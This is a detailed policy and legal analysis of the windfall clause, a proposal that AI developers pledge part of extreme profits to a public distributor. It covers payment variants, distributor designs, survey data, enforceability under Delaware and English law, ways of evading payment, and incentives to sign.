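O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several variants of the clause. The rate could rise smoothly instead of in steps, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check what a company owes. Each company could also negotiate its own terms when it signed. A company more likely to earn a windfall might promise a smaller share, because the same promise would cost it more on average. This would make the clause more acceptable to leading developers, but the companies most likely to pay would pay at the lowest rates.

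They find it especially promising to base payments on a company's market value instead of its profits. Managers can reduce reported profits by spending more, but they can't push down the share price without angering shareholders. But a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit. For example, Prospect thought investors might value Anthropic at over $1 trillion despite its difficulty in making money.

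A company could also pay in shares, by promising to issue new ones to a non-profit organisation if its profits or market value passed a certain level. For example, if a company with 100 million shares issued another 25 million to the non-profit, the non-profit would own 20% of the company and receive 20% of all later dividends. The existing shareholders would bear the cost, because they would then receive only 80% of the dividends. The company wouldn't need any cash to issue the shares.

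One way to arrange this is with contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares only if a specified event occurs. The distributor would hold the bonds from the start and could convert them once the company earned windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend non-voting shares, partly to avoid legal complications. The distributor would then receive income from the company but have no say in how the company used its AI.

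Another variant caps what each investor can earn. Once a share had paid out a fixed amount in dividends, any further dividends on it would go to the distributor, much as OpenAI's original profit cap limited what its first investors could receive. This addresses inequality between individuals more directly, because it limits the gains of a few lucky shareholders whatever the company's size. It could also work when five companies split a market, since the cap depends on each investor's return, not a share of GWP. However, investors who had reached the cap would still hold shares but receive no more dividends from them, and the company might struggle to keep their interests in line with its own.

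Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the non-profit Windfall Trust, considers the original clause "likely insufficient", partly because companies can shift or hide profits. She thinks public ownership of shares would be harder to evade, but a public body would have to acquire the shares early and guess which companies would profit. She also describes a scheme in which developers require companies that automate much of their workforce to pay into a global fund in return for access to advanced models. This would collect from profits that developers never receive, but it would fail if one leading developer sold access without the condition.

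### What the distributor should aim for

O'Keefe and colleagues set four aims for spending the money: effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and company consent.

Effectiveness could mean doing as much good as possible with each dollar, or repairing the harm that AI has done. A distributor trying to do the most good might spend most of its money fighting malaria in countries that AI has barely affected, while one trying to repair harm might support office workers in rich countries who have lost their jobs to AI.

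Accountability measures are meant to keep powerful people from diverting the money. The distributor could publish its reasons for major decisions, reward whistleblowers and require at least two people to approve each payment. Its managers could have a legal duty to act in other people's interests, and outside bodies could review their work.

To be legitimate, a windfall clause must give the people it is meant to benefit some say in how the money is used. They might elect some of the people who manage it or have the right to challenge them in court, and international organisations might influence the spending. Each method favours some people over others. A worldwide election would give the most populous countries the most votes, while an international organisation might give one vote each to a country of ten thousand people and a country of a billion.

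Nobody can force a company to sign a windfall clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest attracting signatories by publicising their generosity and perhaps letting them influence how the distributor spends the money. The second suggestion conflicts with accountability, because one purpose of the clause is to limit the power of rich companies. A company that chose which causes received hundreds of billions of dollars could gain political influence through its donations.

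### Three possible distributors

The *Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund* would employ experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology to find projects that did the most for human welfare. Its managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own. The fund could limit how much any one country received, so that a government that corrupted one manager would gain little.

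The fund could also let an independent organisation monitor its managers and sue them if they neglected its purposes. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed this for charities in general, because state attorneys general are usually the only ones who can sue the people who run an American charity, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

This fund would probably do the most good per dollar, but it would give a small group of experts great influence over what counted as welfare. They would have to decide, for example, whether to spend money on animals or future generations. O'Keefe and colleagues leave those questions open and would require only that the fund respect human rights. They suggest that every country could receive a guaranteed amount, since people in richer countries might object to a global fund that gave them nothing.

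The *Windfall Trust* would instead make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. It could pay the money out or invest it for later generations. Beneficiaries could hold its trustees to their legal duties, and a network of trusts in different countries would make it harder for one government to seize everything. If a trust became corrupt, companies would stop paying into it and support a replacement.

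Equal ownership is easy to justify and leaves people free to decide what they value, but it reduces poverty much less efficiently than giving the money only to the poorest people. If the $488 billion from the 2060 example were shared equally among everyone, each person, rich or poor, would receive $49. If it went only to the poorest billion, they would receive $488 each. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the trust might use its money to buy the company that had paid it, or some of the company's assets. That would return part of the windfall to shareholders and might make companies more willing to sign.

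The *AI for Good Fund* would use AI to pursue the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on matters such as poverty, hunger and health. An oversight body would finance separate teams for areas such as medicine, the environment and infrastructure, and would expand or close them according to their results. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would share control of that body. One team could help people who lost their jobs, perhaps by paying them for useful work that no employer would pay for, such as community service or further study.

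The conflict of interest is clearest here. The teams would need computing power and AI systems, and the signatory might be the best supplier. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a company provide these in place of some of its cash payments, but only when a team asked for them. This could be practical, but someone would have to price the company's own products, and a high price would reduce the company's real contribution. Because governments widely support the goals themselves, the fund would avoid some disputes about values.

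### Global or national distribution

O'Keefe and colleagues treat worldwide distribution as the default, because AI could harm people in countries that have no AI companies to tax. Yelizarova cites a PwC estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would reach the Global South outside China. She also fears that companies will move factories back to rich countries once robots cost less than the lowest-paid workers, which would close a common route out of poverty.

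Even a worldwide fund would have to choose whether to pay countries or individuals. If about 195 countries shared the $488 billion equally, each would receive $2.5 billion. At today's populations, that would be about $250,000 per person in Tuvalu and less than $2 per person in India. Equal payments to individuals would avoid this disparity but would not account for differences in need.

People seem fairly willing to put need first. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey, conducted with the Windfall Trust, of 1,041 people in 64 countries. When asked which regions a fund should serve first, 64% chose the poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty. If money were limited, 55% would prefer to give more to fewer people in real need. These answers fit Yelizarova's proposal to start with the poorest communities and extend payments to everyone as the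 fund grows. However, the researchers recruited participants online, and 67% were under 35, so the survey cannot show what whole populations want. Supporting generosity towards other countries is also easier in a survey than when one's own government is short of money.

Of the same people, 52% preferred a small team of experts to manage a new fund, but 69% preferred a large representative council for one operating worldwide. When asked how to choose the council, 48% favoured selection for expertise, 34% elections and 11% appointment by governments.

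### Cash or public goods

The Windfall Trust model comes close to a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone regardless of income or employment. With cash payments, officials don't have to decide what people need, and there is less room for favouritism. O'Keefe and colleagues think UBI could be part of a windfall programme but shouldn't be all of it. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which finds that cash reduces poverty effectively but that some health programmes, including malaria prevention, do more good for the same money. Because UBI goes to everyone, it also does little to direct help to people AI has harmed.

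Cash also does little to pay for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. A new vaccine might be worth far more to the world than it cost, but nobody would have much reason to spend their dividend on developing it. O'Keefe and colleagues are interested in a method called Liberal Radicalism, in which a central fund adds to people's contributions to projects they like. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If 100 people each give $1, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, the project receives only $100. The method rewards broad support and lets the public choose the projects, but anyone who could register under many names could collect huge subsidies.

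The survey results on cash seem contradictory. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global fund should deliver its resources, 67% wanted cash sent directly to people, and 9% wanted grants to governments or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, since 56% distrusted their own government and the most common worry about a fund was corruption. This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. If it is correct, a distributor might do best to fund clinics and schools through organisations that people trust more than the state.

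A negative income tax is an alternative to basic income. The state pays people whose income is below a certain level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. For example, the state might guarantee $10,000 a year and withdraw 50 cents for every dollar earned, so someone who earned $8,000 would receive $6,000 and someone who earned $20,000 would receive nothing. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, used an automated method to compare 24 policies and recommended building a strategy around a negative income tax. A negative income tax would cost much less than paying everyone the same guarantee, but it requires reliable records of people's incomes, which a global fund would often lack.

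People may lose more than money. In the survey, 52% preferred a future of guaranteed jobs with shorter hours, and 39% preferred a guaranteed income. Many of the first group said that work gave them purpose and social contact. In an essay in *Economic Policy for AGI* that has the same title as the DeepMind paper, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge economic policies partly by whether they support people's agency and democratic power. A basic income might improve recipients' welfare but do badly on this test if they had no control over whether the payments continued.

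Legal rights could give recipients some protection. Yelizarova notes that Alaska's government can reduce its dividend in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, protects the payments under tribal law and holds children's shares in trust until they grow up. Giving people assets they can sell is riskier. When Russia distributed vouchers for shares in state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union, many people who needed cash sold them cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich. A distributor that handed out shares in AI companies would need to prevent the same thing, perhaps by prohibiting their sale.

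### The organisation called the Windfall Trust

The present Windfall Trust shares its name with one of the 2020 sketches and began with a similar plan. In *The Windfall Trust*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, described its study of how to create a fund that belonged to all of humanity. Everyone would be entitled to a share from birth, and payments would start with the most vulnerable people. The institute planned to work out the fund's legal structure, investment rules, payment formula and management. In late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate organisation.

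The Trust now works mainly on public policy. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. *Brief #14* of its newsletter summarised a proposal from Anthropic to reserve UBI-like payments for unprecedented levels of unemployment.

Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* describes a collection of possible responses to AI's economic effects and the organisation's aim of helping individual countries prepare their own plans. This is a considerable change from building one fund for the whole world. Governments already have tax systems and welfare offices, so national plans could take effect sooner, but they would do little for people in countries without the money to carry them out.

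In July 2026 the Trust and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, held a two-day workshop in Washington for 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They considered two very different futures and looked for measures worth taking in either. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports support for using taxes and government purchasing to share AI's wealth, and for wider access to open-source models trained on local data. The participants disagreed sharply about how to finance such measures, which is the problem the windfall clause was supposed to solve.

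## Whether a windfall clause would be legally binding

A company might sign a windfall clause decades before it owed anything. By the time it owed a large sum, it could have different managers and shareholders, and could save hundreds of billions of dollars by not paying. The clause is therefore worth little unless directors have the legal power to agree to it and a court would later enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that both conditions hold in Delaware, where many of the largest US corporations are incorporated.

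### What directors owe to shareholders

Delaware's corporate statute expressly allows companies to donate to charity, although giving away profits seems to conflict with directors' fiduciary duty to use the company's powers in its interests and not their own. Courts also follow the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with reasonable care and without a personal stake. A gift can meet this standard if directors believe it will earn the company goodwill, even if nobody can measure the benefit. The rule exists partly because judges who know how a decision turned out may be too quick to blame the people who made it. It also stops directors from avoiding risks that shareholders would want them to take.

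Corporate gifts in Delaware must also be reasonable in size. Courts use the federal tax code as a guide, and it lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one Delaware case on this, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, in which shareholders of Occidental Petroleum sued over its donations to a museum for its chairman's art collection. Two estimates of the gift's size were 7% and 15–17% of the company's net income. The court approved a settlement that let the gift go ahead, calling it "within the range of reasonableness" without deciding which estimate was right, and the state's Supreme Court agreed. The case is a weak precedent for very large gifts because a judge who approves a settlement decides only whether the compromise is fair, not whether the shareholders would have won.

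The $488 billion payment in the 2060 example is about 9.8% of the company's profits, just under the 10% tax limit. Under the 2020 formula, the payment would exceed that limit once profits passed about 1.9% of GWP.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, given how improbable and distant the payment was, rather than by the size of the eventual payment. They compare the clause to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price and can end up worth nothing or a fortune. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the whole company was worth about $100 million. He later gained more than $5.3 billion from them, but that doesn't mean the grant was excessive in 2005.

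A dispute over Elon Musk's pay has since tested this comparison. In 2018, Tesla's board offered Musk options in twelve parts. Each part required the company to reach a higher market value, from $100 billion to $650 billion, as well as a revenue or earnings target. Tesla had met every target by January 2023, but in 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled the whole package. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) recounts the judge's findings that Musk had controlled the process, that the board had not really bargained with him over the amount, and that shareholders had approved the plan without important information about the directors' conflicts of interest. The business judgment rule therefore did not apply, and the directors had to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

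The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the options in December 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025), the package was worth $55.8 billion, and the shareholder who had sued received $1 in damages. The court reasoned that cancelling the deal could not return both sides to their original positions. It did not decide whether the directors had done wrong, and the law firm Morris James (2026) notes that the justices had varying views on that question.

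The case suggests that a windfall clause is safest if well-informed, independent directors approve it and no executive controls the distributor. The case is less reassuring about whether the distributor could keep the money. Musk had spent years meeting his targets, but a distributor might have done very little in return for the company's promise, so a court could cancel the deal more easily.

### The expected cost of signing

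O'Keefe and colleagues tried to show that the promise would be cheap at the time of signing. They imagined a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, for ever, and a 99% chance of owing nothing. They reduced each payment by 10% for every year of delay, because raising money cost internet software companies about 10% a year. The expected cost in 2010 dollars is then:

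0.01 × $488.12 billion × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + 0.9^43 + …) = $649 million

The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year in the same dollars. By that standard, the promise would be unusually generous but not outlandish.

The usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 for each year, rather than multiply by 0.9. A dollar invested at 10% grows to $1.10 in a year, so a dollar due in a year is worth 1/1.1 dollars today, or about 91 cents instead of 90. Over 41 years, this difference compounds and raises the expected cost to about $1.1 billion. The correction barely weakens the argument, since a large technology company could probably defend a commitment of that size. The assumptions about probability and timing matter far more. The table uses ordinary 10% discounting and keeps the payment at $488 billion a year.

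| Chance of a windfall | Years until payments begin | Expected cost at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $1.1 billion |
| 1% | 10 | $21 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $207 billion |
| 10% | 5 | $333 billion |

The cost rises about 300-fold from the top row to the bottom. The higher probability multiplies it by 10, and the shorter wait multiplies it by about 31. Directors who signed under the bottom row's conditions would have to argue that goodwill, easier hiring and lower political risk were worth about $330 billion to the company.

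They could reply that the clause costs slightly less than a tenth of the expected windfall in every row. But if a court compared the promise with the company's present income, as it would for an ordinary gift, $330 billion would look wildly excessive. The legal argument is therefore strong for a company whose prospects of a windfall are remote, and weakens as large profits come closer. Some leading developers would have a further defence, because directors of a public benefit corporation, a form that Anthropic uses and OpenAI adopted in its restructuring, must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

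### Whether a promise to give is a contract

Courts don't normally enforce a promise to make a gift. A contract requires consideration, meaning each side gives something of value in exchange for what it receives. The distributor could provide consideration by agreeing to publicise the company's generosity or set up charitable programmes, which would make the clause an ordinary contract.

If the distributor gave nothing in return, it could still rely on promissory estoppel, which makes a promise binding if the company should have expected others to act on it, they did act on it, and breaking it would be unjust. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, charities don't have to prove that anyone acted on the promise. California and New York do require this proof, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up the distributor or persuading other companies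 to sign would be enough.

An ordinary contract would still be safer, because the *Restatement* allows courts to limit the remedy under promissory estoppel "as justice requires". A judge asked to enforce a $488 billion payment might award much less.

### Shareholders who object later

If shareholders ignored the clause until the company was about to pay, they would probably be too late to challenge it. Under a doctrine called laches, a court can reject a claim if the plaintiff waited unreasonably long. In Delaware, the usual limit for a claim that directors breached their duties is three years. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, which concerned a ten-year contract to charter ships, the court counted from when the contract was made, because it considered each later payment a legal obligation and not a new wrong.

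A more recent ruling supports this part of the 2020 analysis. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) describes a pension fund's challenge to an agreement that gave the founder of Moelis, an investment bank, extensive rights over decisions that normally belong to the board. The fund sued nine years after the bank made the agreement. The lower court struck down much of the agreement, but in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the fund had waited too long, and that an agreement's continuing effects do not restart the time limit. In May the Supreme Court again counted three years from the disputed act, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Proxy Dissemination Starts Laches Clock For Disclosure Claims* (A&O Shearman, 2026).

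Laches, the defense that a plaintiff waited too long to sue, doesn't protect an act that is void from the start. An act is void in this sense if the company had no lawful means of achieving the same result (O'Connell and Lagoumis 2026). A windfall clause probably wouldn't be void, since Delaware companies may give money to charity, but no court has ruled on such a clause. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that Moelis had fully disclosed its agreement when it first sold shares to the public. A signatory would be wise to disclose its windfall clause just as fully.

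A three-year limit on shareholder challenges works well for a company that signs decades before its windfall. It is less useful if the windfall arrives within three years of signing, as it could at Anthropic's latest growth rate, because a shareholder could still challenge the clause when the money was nearly due. The challenge would also be stronger, because the expected cost at signing would have been much higher.

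A shareholder who sued in time might ask for an injunction forbidding the company to pay. The shareholder would have to show that the claim was sound, that money could not repair the harm, and that the injunction would prevent more harm than it caused. Money can normally make up for lost profits, but Delaware courts seem to treat any threatened breach of fiduciary duty as irreparable harm. The decision would then probably depend on how an injunction affected the distributor, which would have a contractual right to the money. When shareholders of the energy company El Paso tried to change the terms of its sale in 2012, the judge thought they would probably win their case but refused to rewrite the deal at the buyer's expense.

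O'Keefe and colleagues are too confident in concluding that a Delaware court would not block payment. In the *Revlon* takeover case, the court suspended a bidder's contractual rights because the bidder had helped the board shut out a rival. A court might also decline to protect a distributor that knew the directors were breaching their duties.

Other recent changes in Delaware mostly favour boards. After the lower court's ruling on Moelis, the legislature amended the corporate statute to authorise such agreements with shareholders. This could help a distributor that owned shares in the signatory. Senate Bill 21, passed in 2025, further protects companies from shareholder lawsuits. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court was still considering whether these protections were constitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*.

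A signatory could also reincorporate outside Delaware, as Tesla did by moving to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's options. Its directors' duties would then fall under the new state's law, but the contract could still specify that Delaware law governs the promise itself.

### England and China

The most detailed study of the clause outside the US is *England & Wales & Windfalls*, by a law student who shelved the project in 2023. Directors' duties pose little difficulty in England and Wales. Courts there overrule a business decision only if directors acted in bad faith or no reasonable director could have made it. Directors must also consider the long-term consequences of their decisions, as well as profits. A company can make a binding promise without receiving anything in return if it uses a formal document called a deed.

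Competition law poses a small risk. If several AI companies signed windfall clauses and publicly encouraged others to join, the regulator might decide that they were coordinating to reduce competition. It could void the clauses and fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The study considers this unlikely but advises companies not to publicize heavily that they have signed. That advice is hard to reconcile with the argument about directors' duties, because directors justify the clause partly by the goodwill it earns, and it earns little goodwill if few people know about it.

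A more serious problem is that English courts rarely require the parties to a contract to act in good faith. American law implies this duty, and O'Keefe and colleagues rely on it to block some forms of evasion. Even when an English contract expressly requires good faith, judges may interpret it narrowly. The study therefore recommends stating the clause's purpose at the beginning and prohibiting specific ways of avoiding payment.

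*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that a company might do best financially by breaking its promise. Working out what the company owes is fairly easy once it has reported windfall profits, but harder if it breaks the contract earlier, for example by selling its technology before anyone knows what it will earn. An English court awards damages only for losses that both sides could have seen were not unlikely, and it ignores losses that it considers remote speculation. A judge might well see the prospect of one company earning 1% of world output that way.

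Even a company that clearly owed the money might gain by refusing to pay. Suppose it owes $488 billion, has a 50% chance of losing in court and would spend $5 billion on the case. Refusing costs it $249 billion on average, about half as much as paying. If the worst a court can do is order it to pay what it already owed, the company risks only its legal costs, interest and reputation.

The distributor would prefer an order of specific performance, which compels a company to keep its promise. But English courts usually refuse this when money would be an adequate remedy, and they also refuse it when the claimant gave nothing in return for the promise. A company that promised a unique class of shares would be easier to compel than one that promised cash. Issuing new shares usually requires the support of 75% of shareholders, but this would not hinder Google DeepMind, which has a single owner.

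The author also suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, but the company would want to fill the panel with people who doubted that a windfall was coming. The contract could state that both sides consider a windfall realistic, but English courts strike out excessive penalties, and the author thinks they would probably treat this term as one. The author ends the study less confident in an English clause than at the start, and recommends that foreign companies not choose English law. These are a student's conclusions, not a court's, but they identify a gap in the 2020 report, which focuses on whether the promise is valid and gives less attention to what a court would do if the company broke it.

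O'Keefe and colleagues also looked briefly at China, and stress that none of them is an expert on its law. Under the version of China's Company Law that they examined, companies were supposed to observe social morality and "bear social responsibilities", but this was an aspiration that nobody could enforce in court. The state also gave tax deductions for corporate donations. These provisions suggest that Chinese directors would be free to sign a windfall clause, but not that a distributor could make a company pay, especially if the government wanted the company to keep the money.

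### Ways to avoid paying

A signatory might try to move its profits to an affiliated company that hadn't signed. Companies often reduce their taxes in a similar way, but a windfall clause can be harder to avoid. Tax bills often depend on which country the profits are in, whereas a windfall clause can bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits worldwide. The contract would need a broader definition of affiliates to cover a separate company that the same investors or founders set up outside the group.

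Paying dividends first would not work well either. The clause measures profits before the company distributes them, so a dividend doesn't reduce the bill. A company could still try to empty its accounts before the distributor collected, but the law limits dividends. Delaware companies may pay them only out of surplus, after allowing for what they owe, and English companies only out of profits.

The most promising way for a company to escape the clause is to sell its technology to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would fail because the sale price would count as profit. Suppose an AI system is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. If the company sold the system for $2.4 trillion, the clause would take two-thirds of the sale price, leaving shareholders $800 billion. They would lose from any sale below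 $3 trillion.

This argument depends on the clause taking the same share of the sale price as of later profits, which the 2020 formula doesn't do. Suppose GWP is $117 trillion and a signatory sells its technology for $1 trillion while success is still uncertain. If it has no other profits, it owes about $9 billion, less than 1% of the price. If it had kept the technology and later earned 2% of GWP a year, it would have owed about $245 billion a year. The buyer would owe nothing on those profits, so it could offer more than the technology was worth to the signatory's shareholders, and both sides would gain at the public's expense.

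The distributor might not be able to reverse the sale, because English courts will not order a company to break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. The clause would therefore have to prevent such a sale. It could require the signatory to sell important technology only to companies that accepted the clause, or to warn the distributor before selling it, so that the distributor had time to seek an injunction.

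### A company that can outspend or ignore the courts

No drafter can anticipate every loophole, and a company with a windfall could spend enormous sums looking for one. In 2022, Cullen O'Keefe published *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*, a critique that Leike, an AI alignment researcher, had written two years earlier. Leike imagined a signatory with annual profits of $11 trillion and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for just one year. Even if the drafters had spent $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one.

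Leike could find no legal battle in which one side outspent the other by nearly as much. In the "McLibel" case of the 1990s, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two people who had handed out leaflets attacking the company. The defendants spent about £30,000 and mostly represented themselves, so the ratio was below a thousand to one. They lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that the trial had been unfair.

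Leike admitted to making up the numbers, which fit Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling. Under the 2020 formula, a company with profits of $11 trillion in a $117 trillion world economy would owe about $2 trillion. It would have no reason to spend more than that to escape the clause, but it could still outspend the drafters by 200,000 to one.

The comparison also weighs the cost of writing the contract against the cost of fighting over it decades later. Richard Ngo pointed out that the beneficiaries would have just as much reason to spend trillions defending the contract, if they could raise the funds. Brad West doubted that unlimited spending would help, because once both sides have excellent lawyers, the result depends mostly on the evidence and the judge. Another commenter, Paolo Bova, suggested that governments made richer by AI might pay to enforce the clause, although they might have other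 priorities.

O'Keefe was not convinced by the critique, partly for these reasons, and suggested several ways to strengthen the distributor's position. The company could agree in advance to pay the legal costs of anyone enforcing the clause. One recipient, or a small number, could organise a lawsuit more easily than millions of individuals could. The contract could also borrow standard terms from loan agreements, such as rules on accounting and the company's legal home. O'Keefe prefers turning the right to payment into a security that investors can trade. Rich financial institutions would then have their own money at stake, but they, not the public, would receive the payments on any securities they bought.

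These measures assume that the company would obey a court that ruled against it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a signatory with a windfall would be one of the world's most powerful organisations, and might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They argue that the clause slightly reduces this danger by taking some of the company's wealth. The reduction would be very slight, because a company with profits of 2% of GWP would keep about nine-tenths of them before tax.

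O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcing their decisions, and giving the distributor a share in the ownership of the company. But the non-voting shares they recommend would do little to help the distributor enforce the clause. They would also give the distributor access to any AI that could help the signatory in court. But a company that kept its strongest models for internal use could deny having them, and the distributor would need a court to make it hand them over.

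## Whether AI companies would sign, and how that changes the race

A windfall clause is voluntary, so it can bind only companies that see some advantage in signing. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a signatory would earn goodwill, find it easier to hire and face less risk of hostile government action. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe another possible advantage, which is that companies that have agreed to share the winnings have less reason to cut corners on safety to win the race.

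### Goodwill and political risk

O'Keefe and colleagues treat the windfall clause as a form of corporate social responsibility, something costly that companies do for society without being legally required to. Some studies they cite find that companies with good social records also do better financially. But financial success may also lead to better social records, since profitable companies can afford more good works. David Vogel, one of their sources, thinks responsibility makes business sense for only some companies, mainly those that have built their brand on it and those so visible that activists target them. The leading AI companies belong to the second group.

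A company might sign a windfall clause for political reasons. If one company earned 1% of the world's output while many people lost their jobs, governments would probably want to tax it heavily or nationalise it. A company that expects to lose the money anyway might as well promise it early and get the credit. A foreign government might also hesitate to seize a company that had promised its citizens a share, and other countries would object if it did.

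This protection would be weaker in the United States. If the distributor paid everyone in the world equally, Americans would receive about 4% of the money, so the US government could offer its voters far more by taxing the company directly. It could collect that tax in addition to the payments the clause requires. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a suitable tax could replace the payments, and that an independent body could decide which taxes qualify.

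### Whether responsible companies pay lower wages

Signing could also help companies recruit AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study that found that wages were 38% lower at companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility than at companies with a poor one.

*Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (Nyborg and Zhang, 2011) combined official records on about 109,000 full-time employees in Norway with surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents picked up to five ideal employers and ticked the qualities they associated with each. A company's social responsibility score was the share of respondents choosing it who ticked that quality.

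The 38% figure compares a company with a score of 1 to a company with a score of 0, though real scores ranged from 0 to 0.88. It also does not account for differences between industries, and oil companies may pay more than hospitals for reasons unrelated to reputation. Controlling for industry reduces the estimate to 24% for men. Controlling for other features of the company, such as equality between the sexes, reduces it to 18% for men and about 6% for women. These percentages are differences in logarithms, which overstate large gaps, so 38% corresponds to wages about 32% lower. On the 18% estimate, men's wages would differ by only about 3% between two companies whose scores were one standard deviation apart.

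Even that difference in pay may not mean that people accept less to work for responsible companies. The records gave yearly pay but not hours, so shorter working weeks might explain the lower pay. Nyborg and Zhang's preliminary analysis of young professionals' self-reported hourly wages found no clear relationship with their employers' reputations.

Other research makes it plausible that signing would attract researchers who worry about AI's effects on society. Columbia Business School describes work by Vanessa Burbano in which workers asked for less pay from companies that advertised their social responsibility, and top performers were the most willing to give up wages. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, argues that a good reputation helps a company recruit responsible people and avoid irresponsible ones. But the advantage would shrink if every rival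 signed too, because researchers could no longer use the clause to choose between employers. It would also shrink as AI systems took over more of the research.

### Why the likeliest winners have the least reason to sign

A company that signed would start to benefit from goodwill and easier hiring right away, and would pay much later, if ever. This is a good trade for a company that is unlikely to earn a windfall. As a windfall becomes more likely, the goodwill is worth about the same but the expected payment grows, by a factor of hundreds in the examples worked out for Delaware directors. At some point signing no longer makes financial sense, and the companies most likely to earn a windfall reach that point first.

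O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the worry that signing would look like a boast about future profits. They argue that because managers must look after shareholders, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. But if so, most signatories could be companies that will never owe anything.

Signing could also lead to moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good because one feels entitled to. The delay between credit and payment makes this more of a concern, since a signatory could enjoy a reputation for generosity for decades without paying anything, whereas an ordinary donor has at least given some money away. A company might also use the clause as political cover, for example by pointing to it while resisting safety rules. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many policies are worth having despite this risk, which is true, but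 they don't estimate how large the effect would be. They cite studies in which people gave more to charity after committing in advance, though it is uncertain how well this applies to companies.

### Investors and innovation

If two companies have equal prospects and only one has signed, investors should prefer the one that hasn't, because it will keep more of any windfall. The clause could then deprive the more public-spirited company of funding and help its rival win. O'Keefe and colleagues say that if such perverse incentives are unavoidable, a clause might not be worth pursuing.

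The proposed remedy is to pay the distributor in non-voting shares instead of cash. The company could then raise money by selling preferred shares, which would have a stronger claim on the windfall than the distributor's shares. But this priority matters mainly when there is too little money for everyone, and the distributor collects only when the company is extraordinarily profitable. Paying in shares also doesn't reduce the cost by itself, since a company can always sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back.

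New investors would be fully protected only if the clause exempted their shares, but then it would cover a smaller fraction of profits each time the company issued new ones. Suppose a company has 100 shares when it signs and later issues another 300 that are exempt. The clause would cover a quarter of the profits, so the top rate of 50% would take only 12.5% of each additional dollar of profit. A start-up could easily reach this point through ordinary fundraising, without trying to evade the clause.

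The clause could also discourage innovation. A project that earns 20% a year before tax earns 15.8% after US corporate tax. If the company couldn't deduct its windfall payments, the project would earn 11.8% in the clause's 20% bracket and 5.8% in the 50% bracket. For a company that has to pay investors about 10% a year, the project would be unprofitable only in the 50% bracket. This calculation exaggerates the effect on research, because research spending reduces profits in the year it occurs and so reduces the windfall payment too. But a company gets no such reduction for spending before its profits reach these brackets.

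*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 forum post, points out that tax and the clause together could even take more than 100% of additional profits. This could happen if governments raised taxes sharply after a windfall, because the clause counts profits before tax and US law normally limits the deduction for donations. Counting profits after tax would solve this.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the effect on innovation would be small, because such unlikely profits make up little of a company's present value. They also argue that losing some innovations would be acceptable if those innovations put the public at risk. A charge on profits is a poorly targeted way to discourage risky innovations, since it applies equally to a new medicine and an unsafe AI system. In a dangerous race, however, reducing the reward for winning could be useful.

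### A model of the race

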